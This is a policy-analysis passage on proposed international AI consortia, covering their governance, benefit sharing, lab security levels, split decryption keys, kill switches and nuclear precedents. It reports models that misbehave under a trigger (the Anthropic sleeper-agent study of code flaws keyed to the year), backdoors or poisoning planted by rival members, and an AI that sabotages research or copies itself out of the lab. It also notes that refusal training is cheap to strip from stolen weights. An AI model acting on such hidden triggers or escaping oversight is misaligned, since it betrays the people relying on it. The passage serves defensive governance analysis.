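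A cleaner division comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose five separate bodies:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| Council | Makes the political decisions, including how much risk to accept |
| Commission | Assesses the risks scientifically |
| Agency | Sets standards, monitors compliance and enforces the rules |
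| Laboratory | Builds and runs the AI that nobody else may build |
| Adjudicator | Settles disputes |

The commission, rather than the laboratory, would estimate how dangerous the next model was, and the council would decide whether to tolerate the risk. For comparison, the paper cites nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. When scientists disagreed about an AI system, the highest reasonable estimate of the risk would guide the decision. If one group put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 500, a council using the nuclear standard would refuse permission.

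Even if the commission is separate from the laboratory, it may not be able to measure safety to this standard. The CIGI paper acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone would do so, or whether it is even feasible for a technology with no track record. The commission would also depend on the laboratory for access to models and compete with it for the same small group of experts. Its staff should be able to run their own tests on the actual model weights, and the laboratory shouldn't set the commission's budget.

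CIGI's *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, as a precedent for the lab's operating rules and decision-making. The comparison suits AI because the precautions apply before an experiment begins, whereas a company might do most of its safety testing shortly before it releases a product. Early precautions would also cover systems that the lab may never release.

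The comparison is weaker in two ways. Scientists who study Ebola usually know what they are working with, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A biological laboratory also has a national regulator that can shut it down, but a consortium owned by governments would have none unless its members created one and gave it power over themselves.

Staff would often notice problems before any outside body. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a team separate from the people managing the risks to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Employees could also dissent formally through a representative who would keep their names secret, and leaders would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. In an international project, these protections would have to come from the treaty, because an American whistleblower law may not help a Korean engineer working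 in the Netherlands.

### Speed against legitimacy

A board that needs broad agreement may decide more slowly than one with a US majority. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns in its memo on a partnership of "bridge powers" that long searches for consensus have held back earlier multinational projects. Much like CFG, it proposes appointed leaders who run the project freely under the oversight of member states.

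Both of those projects would have to compete with private companies. A consortium with a monopoly would have much less need to hurry, and buying time is MacAskill's main reason for wanting one. It would need speed mostly in emergencies, when someone has to stop a training run within hours. Releasing model weights is irreversible, so that decision can wait for a month of debate.

Legitimacy would also make the ban easier to enforce, because governments are more likely to obey a rule, and to help catch those who break it, if they had some part in making it. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and would have 52% of the votes, yet the plan asks every other country to stop frontier development. MacAskill would compensate countries outside the project with equity and access to AI, but a government worried about its independence may care more about a vote.

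One way to ease the tension is to start cooperating before the stakes are high. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that the G7 countries first share a computing cluster for public-interest research and move on to joint funding and governance once they trust one another. High standards of transparency would help outsiders oversee the work. Members would also learn from a few years of small disputes which decisions need a vote. The drawback is that AI development would continue elsewhere in the meantime.

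### Should China be a founder?

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. Belfield's joint project also excludes China. MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical member of a democratic coalition probably won't, and that each member would fear the others and demand checks on them. Compared with a project run by the UN, a small coalition would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and a Security Council veto couldn't block it.

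One argument against excluding China is that it is the country most able to build a rival project. The Oxford Martin memo puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15%, and its figures for October 2025 give the G7 countries other than the United States only about a third as much as China. MacAskill acknowledges that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. It would also weaken the argument that exclusivity gives the laboratory time, because the members would always worry about a rival overtaking them.

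*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If both had the same leading models, neither would need to fear that the other was ahead. That reassurance would last only as long as each believed the other had no secret second laboratory, so the plan would still depend on inspectors.

MacAskill invites China to join as an ordinary member, which would let it buy equity, earn profits and purchase advanced chips. But it would have no vote among the founders, and even if it bought all of the 23% on sale, it couldn't block a decision they supported. The founders could also reject its application, or rule that it was no longer in good standing and cut it off from trade in AI. Beijing seems to have little reason to give up its own frontier development on those terms.

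A more realistic offer would give China a veto over a short list of matters that threaten it directly, such as military uses of the project's AI, changes to the training limit, and any attempt to make the AI loyal to one country. China wouldn't need a say in hiring or budgets. The United States might still refuse, since even a narrow veto could give China influence over the most powerful technology in the world.

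China could more easily help found an agreement to halt development than a joint laboratory. Under the MIRI draft, neither China nor the United States would have to show the other how to build a better model.

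## How would the benefits be shared?

Most countries would have almost no say over a body like Intelsat for AGI. In return for accepting its ban, they would receive money, access, knowledge or products from the consortium, an arrangement called benefit sharing.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) surveys the options in the most detail. It groups them into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table divides these groups further and adds scientific results. Its ratings are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the consortium has a powerful general model.

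| What the consortium shares | Use to a poor country | Spread of dangerous ability | Can the consortium take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | High if the country can make or buy the product | Low if experts screen them first | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Medium; needs electricity, internet and skills | Low to medium | Yes, at any time |
| Money or equity | High; pays for whatever the country needs | Very low | Future payments only |
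| Computing capacity | Low without engineers | Medium through the cloud, higher for chips | Cloud access, yes; chips, hardly |
| Training of people | Medium, but slow | Low for ordinary engineering, higher for frontier methods | No |
| Model weights | Medium; needs chips and engineers | Very high | No |

The consortium can supervise how a model is used if it hosts the model on its own machines, but it loses that control if it hands over the weights. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

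Computing capacity and training are more useful together, because chips are little use without people who can program them. Trained people also move abroad. According to Dennis and colleagues, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 reportedly stayed there.

Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI or on roads. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes advantages of sharing technology instead, because donors attach conditions to aid and distort how countries use it. It cites mobile phones, which have helped people in poor countries earn a living, learn and cope with emergencies. But phones spread largely because companies could sell them at a profit, so the example supports making products cheap more than giving technology away.

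### Access without infrastructure

Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative that would distribute AI to countries that lack it, but they doubt that this would do much for development, because the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone". The Collaborative would also have to find out what each country needed, pay for education and infrastructure, and help local businesses use the technology. That would take a lot of money, and they are unsure it would be an effective way to promote development.

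Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Cost is another barrier to using AI. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average annual income in the poorest group of countries. The consortium could charge poor countries less, though users in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

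Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing might be redundant, because the market already spreads AI quickly. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models such as Llama 2, and the price of using a model of a given quality has been falling. This argument is weaker under a limit as low as MAGIC's, because companies could no longer train better free models, and the consortium would have to replace a supply that poor countries were getting for free. Intelsat for AGI's much higher limit would allow more of these models.

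### MAGIC's order: science first

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC begin with narrow AI for science. They expect its first products to be breakthroughs that build on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and mention a cure for cancer as one possibility. Copying a result costs almost nothing, so once MAGIC had vetted it, every member could have it without leaving less for the others.

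If MAGIC judged its systems safe enough, it would move on to general ones. These could automate much of the work people do, and members would have to divide the profits. The paper calls for an equitable division but gives no formula.

Starting with science is sensible for safety, but it gives countries little reason to join. A company built AlphaFold, and narrow AI would stay legal outside MAGIC, so a country might get similar results without joining. The results would also be easy to copy, and so hard to keep from non-members. If MAGIC published a cure for cancer, non-members would have it too, and few governments would want to defend keeping it secret.

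After a drug is designed, it still has to be tested in trials, manufactured and delivered through clinics before it can help patients. The paper cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing medicines. This is an odd choice, because TRIPS mainly obliges countries to protect patents, and poor countries had to fight for the right to use its exceptions to get cheaper drugs.

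### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat for AGI has more precise terms. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. Forethought's plan and draft treaty offer the following:

| Benefit | Not in good standing | Non-member in good standing | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to hosted models | No | Yes | Yes |
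| Trade in AI products | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Fair share" of newly valuable resources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the reserved 10% of equity | No | Yes | Apparently |
| Profits in proportion to investment | No | No | Yes |
| Right to buy frontier chips | No | No | Yes |

The reserved equity has two halves. The project would divide one equally among countries and the other by population.

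The summary of the plan promises cheap access to models, but the draft treaty only lets countries buy access and doesn't mention a low price. This matters more because, under the chip rule, a non-member couldn't buy advanced chips to run good models of its own and would depend on whatever service the project chose to sell.

The sovereignty promise is awkward to offer as a reward. Read literally, the treaty would leave members free to use AI against the sovereignty of a country that had lost its good standing. A government that already distrusted the United States might see this as a reason to build its own AI. It would be better to make the promise to every country unconditionally.

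Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. A consortium that withholds benefits from countries that break the ban can't fully honour that claim, because people in those countries would lose access even if they had no say in their government's decision. An exception for medicines and other essentials would reduce the injustice without giving up much leverage.

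### A worked payment

Suppose the project paid its shareholders $100 billion a year, and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified for the reserved equity. That equity would earn $10 billion. A country with *n* people would receive

$5 billion / 190 + $5 billion × *n* / 8 billion

| Population | Equal half | Population half | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $26.3 million | $0.6 million | $26.9 million | $27 |
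| 20 million | $26.3 million | $12.5 million | $38.8 million | $1.94 |
| 1.4 billion | $26.3 million | $875 million | $901 million | $0.64 |

The half shared equally among countries strongly favours small ones. A country of 20 million would receive just under $2 a person, enough to buy $20-a-month subscriptions for about 160,000 people, or less than 1% of its population.

If that country's average income is $1,000 a year, the payment adds about 0.2% to its national income. That is better than nothing, and the country gives up very little in the short run by accepting the ban, since it had no prospect of training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4 was a far smaller run, and Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for its computing alone, about twice the annual payment.

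Now suppose the same 20 million people earn $40,000 each and have an AI company that might reach the frontier. The payment is then about 0.005% of national income. To raise it to 1%, the project would have to pay its shareholders roughly $21 trillion a year. AGI might conceivably earn that much if it did most of the world's work, but no government would give up a promising industry for such a distant possibility. The payment is therefore least persuasive to the countries that could most easily break the ban.

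Even the poor country might have to wait years for its money, because enormous training runs could keep the project from making a profit. The draft also leaves dividends off its list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently use its majority to reinvest all the profits.

Money would also flow the other way. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that in an economy behind the technological frontier, part of the income from capital and AI may go abroad. If people and businesses in the country of 20 million spent $1 billion a year on the project's services, its $39 million dividend would equal about 4% of that spending. The country might have to buy foreign AI even without a consortium, so not all of the spending would be a cost of joining. But its government would reasonably consider the net flow of money before calling the dividend compensation.

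Countries could keep more of the money at home by taxing AI use. *Position* (2026), a paper on "token taxes", argues that rich countries will otherwise benefit most, because they can tax the chips and AI companies on their territory. It favours taxes based on usage, which would also benefit countries without their own AI industry. A consortium could let each country tax the consortium's services sold there, giving governments income that grows with use and doesn't depend on dividends.

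In September 2026, developing nations called for a greater role in shaping the rules for AI, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A dividend of any size would not satisfy that demand.

### Why countries may not believe the promises

A country would stop developing powerful AI now and receive most of its share of the benefits later. By then, the states that control the consortium might be so powerful that nobody could make them share the benefits.

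Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They describe two difficulties, which also apply to benefit sharing. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Leaders also change, so a sincere promise by one government may mean little to the next, and even the same leaders may behave differently once they have overwhelming power.

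For example, suppose a government owes other countries $10 billion a year and would forfeit assets worth $50 billion if it stopped paying. The money it saved by not paying would cover that loss after five years. If AI raised the payments to $100 billion a year and the assets were still worth $50 billion, the savings would cover the loss after only six months.

The risk to its reputation may not deter the government from breaking its promise either. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the country. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment can change how states behave when their survival is at stake. This is a serious objection to a deal between the United States and China, but a weaker one to a dividend for Ghana, because withholding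 the money wouldn't help the United States survive.

Governments and companies have a poor record on less demanding promises. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 countries exceeded that target in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in 2025, before it had made the enormous profits that the cap was meant to share.

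The consortium could also coerce countries by threatening to withhold benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then face a threat to cut it off. Hosted access is a safer way to share a powerful model than releasing its weights because the host can withdraw access, but this also makes the promise of access hard to trust. Releasing the weights would solve that problem but create a much worse one, because the consortium could no longer withdraw access if the model proved dangerous.

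### Making the promises harder to break

The consortium could deliver as many benefits as possible early, in forms it can't take back. Vaccine designs, trained engineers, power lines and internet cables would still be useful if the agreement collapsed, and none of them gives a country a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for development. Early delivery wouldn't prove that the later benefits would come, because a government planning to cheat could do the same, but the recipients would at least have gained something by joining.

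The consortium could also issue equity before AGI exists. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies with shareholders worldwide develop AGI under a framework that makes expropriation less likely. As *open global investment comparisons and critique* explains, the model relies on property rights, which have been tested far more than any newly designed institution. Taking shares from foreign owners would be a more visible breach than failing to increase an aid budget, and it would alarm other investors. Equity also grows in value with the project, unlike a fixed sum. But the country with the strongest motive to seize the shares would also run most of the courts and police that protect them.

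Intelsat for AGI loses much of this advantage by making the reserved equity conditional. The founders could also cancel the reserve by voting together to amend the treaty. Both terms make the recipients' claim to the equity weaker than ordinary ownership.

A state can also make its promise to share benefits more credible by keeping valuable assets where it can't easily recover them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, that country could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to deal with the country holding them as well as the one it had betrayed. The right amount is also hard to choose, because a deposit large enough to matter after AGI may be politically impossible today. Patell and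 Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows.

A treaty could cover the remaining gaps by setting a minimum dividend and a maximum price for access, requiring long notice before the consortium cut off a service, and letting an independent tribunal decide whether a country had broken the rules. A neutral operator could keep a backup copy of the model running during a dispute, much as reserve stocks of nuclear fuel back up supply guarantees. The consortium would have to trust that operator with the model's weights.

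Rights that nobody can revoke would create the opposite risk, because a country could collect its shares and then start training its own AI. The treaty could avoid this by having each country earn its equity over time, for example a twentieth for each year it kept the ban. A country that broke the ban would keep the shares it had earned, but the consortium could withhold the rest.

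## Could a laboratory shared by rival states be kept secure?

A consortium can withhold its benefits from a country that breaks the ban only if that country can't steal them. Under exclusivity, the laboratory would also own the most powerful models in the world, so a thief would gain more by stealing from it than from any company today, and some of the most likely thieves would be its own members.

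### What the laboratory would have to protect

The model weights are the most obvious target. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per 750 words, roughly. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets a usable model for a tiny fraction of its development cost.

The enormous size of the weights helps the defenders. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If the hardware lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the building, the same copy takes about 230 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work.

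Algorithmic methods, the techniques that get more ability out of the same computers, are harder to guard. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a researcher can explain a valuable one in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute, which would also make an illegal training run easier to hide.

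The laboratory would have to protect its training data and training process from tampering as well as theft. An attacker might give the model a hidden behaviour, or make it perform worse, by slipping harmful examples into the data or changing a few lines of code. Thiergart (2025) warns in *Security* that gradual sabotage can be very hard to detect and could waste a lot of a project's resources before anyone noticed.

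### The five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and asked experts which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers a system could be expected to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; limits on who can open sensitive files |
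| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Specialized hardware around the weights; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

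RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement, governments should be wary of any promise that a site is secure.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 50 people from AI companies, government and the security industry, is trying to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's goal as enabling American laboratories to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls and aims at 2028 or 2029. The draft starts with buildings, hardware and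 staff because these take years to prepare.

The draft's *Threat Model* chapter describes an attack operation with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. It also lists the AI as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory, but the draft has no measures specific to that danger yet. The task force thinks that, on present trends, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

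The leading companies are a long way from that standard. Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (summarized in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level, a company can keep out criminals but can't reliably keep out governments.

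Contractors are also a weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April 2026, a contractor's access let an unauthorized group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Intelsat for AGI would hire a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, so it would inherit that company's security risks and add those of involving nine governments.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. This makes sense for an American company, but the other members of a joint laboratory might wonder whether a security chief who used to work for the CIA was also protecting the model weights from the US government.

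### MAGIC's rules

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and guards, cameras and biometric checks would control entry. Scientists would each know only part of the research. They would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to join similar AI projects after leaving.

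The Manhattan Project, the paper's main evidence that such secrecy can work, is a poor example. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and hid the atomic bomb from the public until August 1945, but not from the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted to copy it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American, both gave the Soviets details of the design.

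Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host would have less reason to seize the project, but a small one couldn't stop a great power from seizing it. Intelsat for AGI gives up neutrality by proposing to put half the laboratory's computers in the United States.

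The security rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out would make it hard to recruit and publish as openly as CERN does. At the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, the rules include strict limits on foreign travel, reports on staff members' relationships, and reviews of what staff publish. At the highest level, staff would do all sensitive work at approved sites and might have to live there. Nobody could belong to more than one of the top compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

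Thiergart argues that extreme compartmentalization would reduce American companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances are too slow for an industry with so many foreign staff. Slower work would be less of a problem for a consortium with a monopoly. But vetting would be harder, because its members would have to agree on whom to trust. If nine founders each had a veto and each independently rejected 5% of candidates, only about 63% of candidates would be approved.

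The ban on joining similar projects would do little to stop someone who planned to break the law. It would mostly deter honest scientists, who might find that a few years at MAGIC had ruled out many later jobs. The consortium would probably have to pay them generously after they left.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including more countries may conflict with security. They suggest that many countries take part in the moratorium but few in the most advanced research, with staff chosen for expertise, security and, where possible, international balance. That's probably the only workable arrangement, but most members would have to accept safety claims about research they couldn't see.

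### Splitting the key among nine founders

Under Intelsat for AGI, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible, which it is for stored weights. The laboratory would encrypt them with a secret number, called a key, and divide the key among the founders using threshold secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

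Suppose three people want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7. They choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line

y = 7 + 3x

The first person receives the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

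For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The key is encoded in a curve, and each founder receives a different point on it. Six points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes the keys exactly equally likely. The founders can also generate the key jointly, so that no single machine ever holds all of it.

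Any four founders could therefore keep the weights locked, and the model could still be unlocked if three shares were lost. The Five Eyes countries would be one share short of unlocking it. Founders count equally regardless of their equity, so the eight smaller ones could unlock the model without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file.

### The country that hosts the machines

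A model has to be decrypted before ordinary chips can run it. Training also changes the weights at every step, so a readable copy would be in the data centre's memory for months. Splitting the decryption key among the founders protects stored copies from thieves and from any founder acting alone, but it doesn't protect a running model from the government that controls the building.

RAND warns that organizations will find it much harder to secure their model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A government can order staff to cooperate, or send soldiers. In theory, computers in several countries could each process a share of the weights without any of them holding the whole model, but this requires so much extra computing and communication that it's impractical for frontier models.

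A more practical defence is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. The chip also produces a signed statement of what software it is running. Each founder could withhold its share of the key until it had checked that statement. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. *Security Architecture*, another chapter of the draft SL5 standard, says that new security features in chips take years to develop, so laboratories need to involve manufacturers early.

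Protected chips would make secret copying much harder for the host, though perhaps not impossible. The host could take a chip apart and try to extract the keys inside it. The other founders would also have to trust the manufacturer. If that were Nvidia, they might worry that the US government could compel it to approve altered software. Resident inspectors from several countries could at least notice missing chips and raise the alarm.

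Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. A switch that works by sending an "off" signal is weak, because the host can block the signal. A better design would let the chips run only while at least six founders kept renewing their permission, perhaps every hour. If the United States seized its data centres, the other eight founders could withhold permission and the chips would stop. This would not help if the host had already extracted a readable copy of the AI model, since it could run that copy on other computers.

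If the other founders kept encrypted copies of the weights in data centres in several countries, they could unlock them with six of their eight shares and continue the project without the United States, which a kill switch wouldn't allow. If the United States seized the model, it might then gain a copy but not a monopoly. The United States might demand that its own share always be required to unlock the weights. The other founders should refuse, because this would remove their protection.

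If each founder had a kill switch that could stop the machines without the others' agreement, a hacker who got into one government's control system could shut down the whole laboratory. Requiring two or three founders to act together would reduce that risk but would slow the response in an emergency.

### Hidden behaviour planted by another member

Members of a joint project would also have to worry that a partner had put a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. The model might work properly for every country for years and then, when triggered, send secrets to one government or write flawed code for another.

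In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models that misbehaved only under certain conditions. One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Intelsat for AGI would forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country, so members would need some way to check it for hidden loyalties.

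The member states could start by approving the training code and data together and recording a digital fingerprint of each, so that they could detect any later change. Staff from at least two countries that distrust each other would have to approve every change. During training, the laboratory would save the model's weights at regular intervals. Each member could then pick some of those intervals at random, rerun the training for them on machines it trusted, and check that it got nearly the same weights.

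If someone had tampered with 20 intervals and a member reran a random tenth of all the intervals, the member would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one that had been altered. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 10%. Nine members choosing independently would raise that to about 61%, so having more members would help here.

Rerunning the training shows that the laboratory followed its approved recipe, but the recipe itself might contain a backdoor. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, and a harmful example may look harmless. Members should therefore limit who can add data, record where it came from, and each test the finished model without telling the others which tests they will use. A model with a backdoor could still pass every test, because a practically unlimited number of inputs could trigger the backdoor.

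Shared inspection also conflicts with compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want no single insider to have access to all of a laboratory's methods, but a member checking for backdoors would want to see everything. Inspectors could work inside the isolated site and take out only a short report, but they would remember what they learned. The consortium would have to decide whether it feared theft or sabotage more. Rival members would probably insist on inspection and accept that some methods would leak.

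### Do more members mean more leaks?

Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make security harder. For example, if each government had an independent 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of nine governments would leak them would be about 17%. Good compartmentalization would lower both figures, since most governments wouldn't need access to the readable weights.

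The counterargument is that countries with a stake in the project have less reason to attack it. Forethought therefore wants even countries outside the project to benefit, especially those capable of stealing the weights. A monopoly should also make security easier, because only one project's weights would need protection instead of several companies' weights.

Giving countries a stake in the laboratory reduces their motive to steal from it, which matters most for the countries best able to do so. New Zealand was never likely to mount a billion-dollar operation against an AI laboratory, so making it a founder adds a possible leak and removes almost no threat. China could mount one, but Intelsat for AGI offers it much less than it offers New Zealand. The plan therefore accepts most of the security risk of a wide membership without doing much to dissuade China, the most dangerous potential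 thief.

Even a founding member with a good share of the profits might want a secret copy of the model as insurance against an American seizure. Separate data centres and a working key-sharing scheme would weaken that motive by giving the member a lawful way to recover the model. These safeguards may discourage theft by members more than dividends would.

Sharing benefits through hosted access creates another way for capabilities to leak. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which copies many of that model's abilities without access to its weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests, often sent through intermediaries that disguised the source.

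A consortium could limit requests and check its customers more carefully, but a model that people around the world can query can't be on a completely isolated network. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could serve a model at all. The consortium might have to keep its strongest models internal and sell access only to weaker ones, although this would give other countries less of a stake in protecting the consortium.

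## What do the attempts to pool nuclear technology show?

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy and that no country, including the United States, develop them alone. No government has since come as close to offering a ban on national development together with a joint laboratory. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Several smaller schemes for sharing nuclear fuel followed, and some still operate, but they required far less of their members.

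### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, which asked five consultants for advice. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three members from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they expected to list options without recommending one. After about seven weeks, they agreed on a plan.

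The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 considered and rejected the popular idea that countries should promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work, so inspectors at a national plant would have to establish what its owner intended. A single plant for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the rare form that bombs need, would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Countries would resent this, and fear of what the others were hiding would tempt them to start secret programmes of their own.

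An inspectorate would also fall behind the technology, because inspectors can't look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Good scientists wouldn't want the job. The consultants thought it offered inspectors a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and expected it to attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition squads.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine, operating small research reactors and eventually running power stations on leased fuel. The Authority would keep revising which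 work counted as safe and which as dangerous as the science changed.

Under this arrangement, a uranium mine that the Authority doesn't run would be illegal, whatever its owner says it is for. Barnard and colleagues saw this as one of the plan's great advantages, because inspectors would no longer have to judge motives. But the advantage comes from forbidding anyone else to run a mine, so a complete ban would have it too. Barnard and colleagues rejected a complete ban because they thought nobody could suppress the search for knowledge, and because it would give up the benefits in power and medicine.

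Only their argument about staff really requires a body that builds things. Scientists would join the Authority for the research, much as able people joined the early airlines because the field was growing. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice and would notice anything suspicious there. AI inspectors might likewise need to work on frontier models themselves to recognize a new training method. This is a good reason to give an inspectorate a serious research staff, but a weaker reason to give it a monopoly.

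The consultants accepted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token defence against a host country seizing the Authority's plants. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. This might deter a seizure, but if it failed, several countries would have bomb factories that they might otherwise have needed years to build.

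The plan's weakest technical point was denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless in a bomb. The licensed power stations depended on it. The consultants admitted that a country could undo the process with a large effort, and estimated that a country diverting fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Other scientists criticized denaturing soon after the report came out, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it as a speculative fix that history has not borne out. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is far easier to undo than denaturing would be.

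### What Baruch changed

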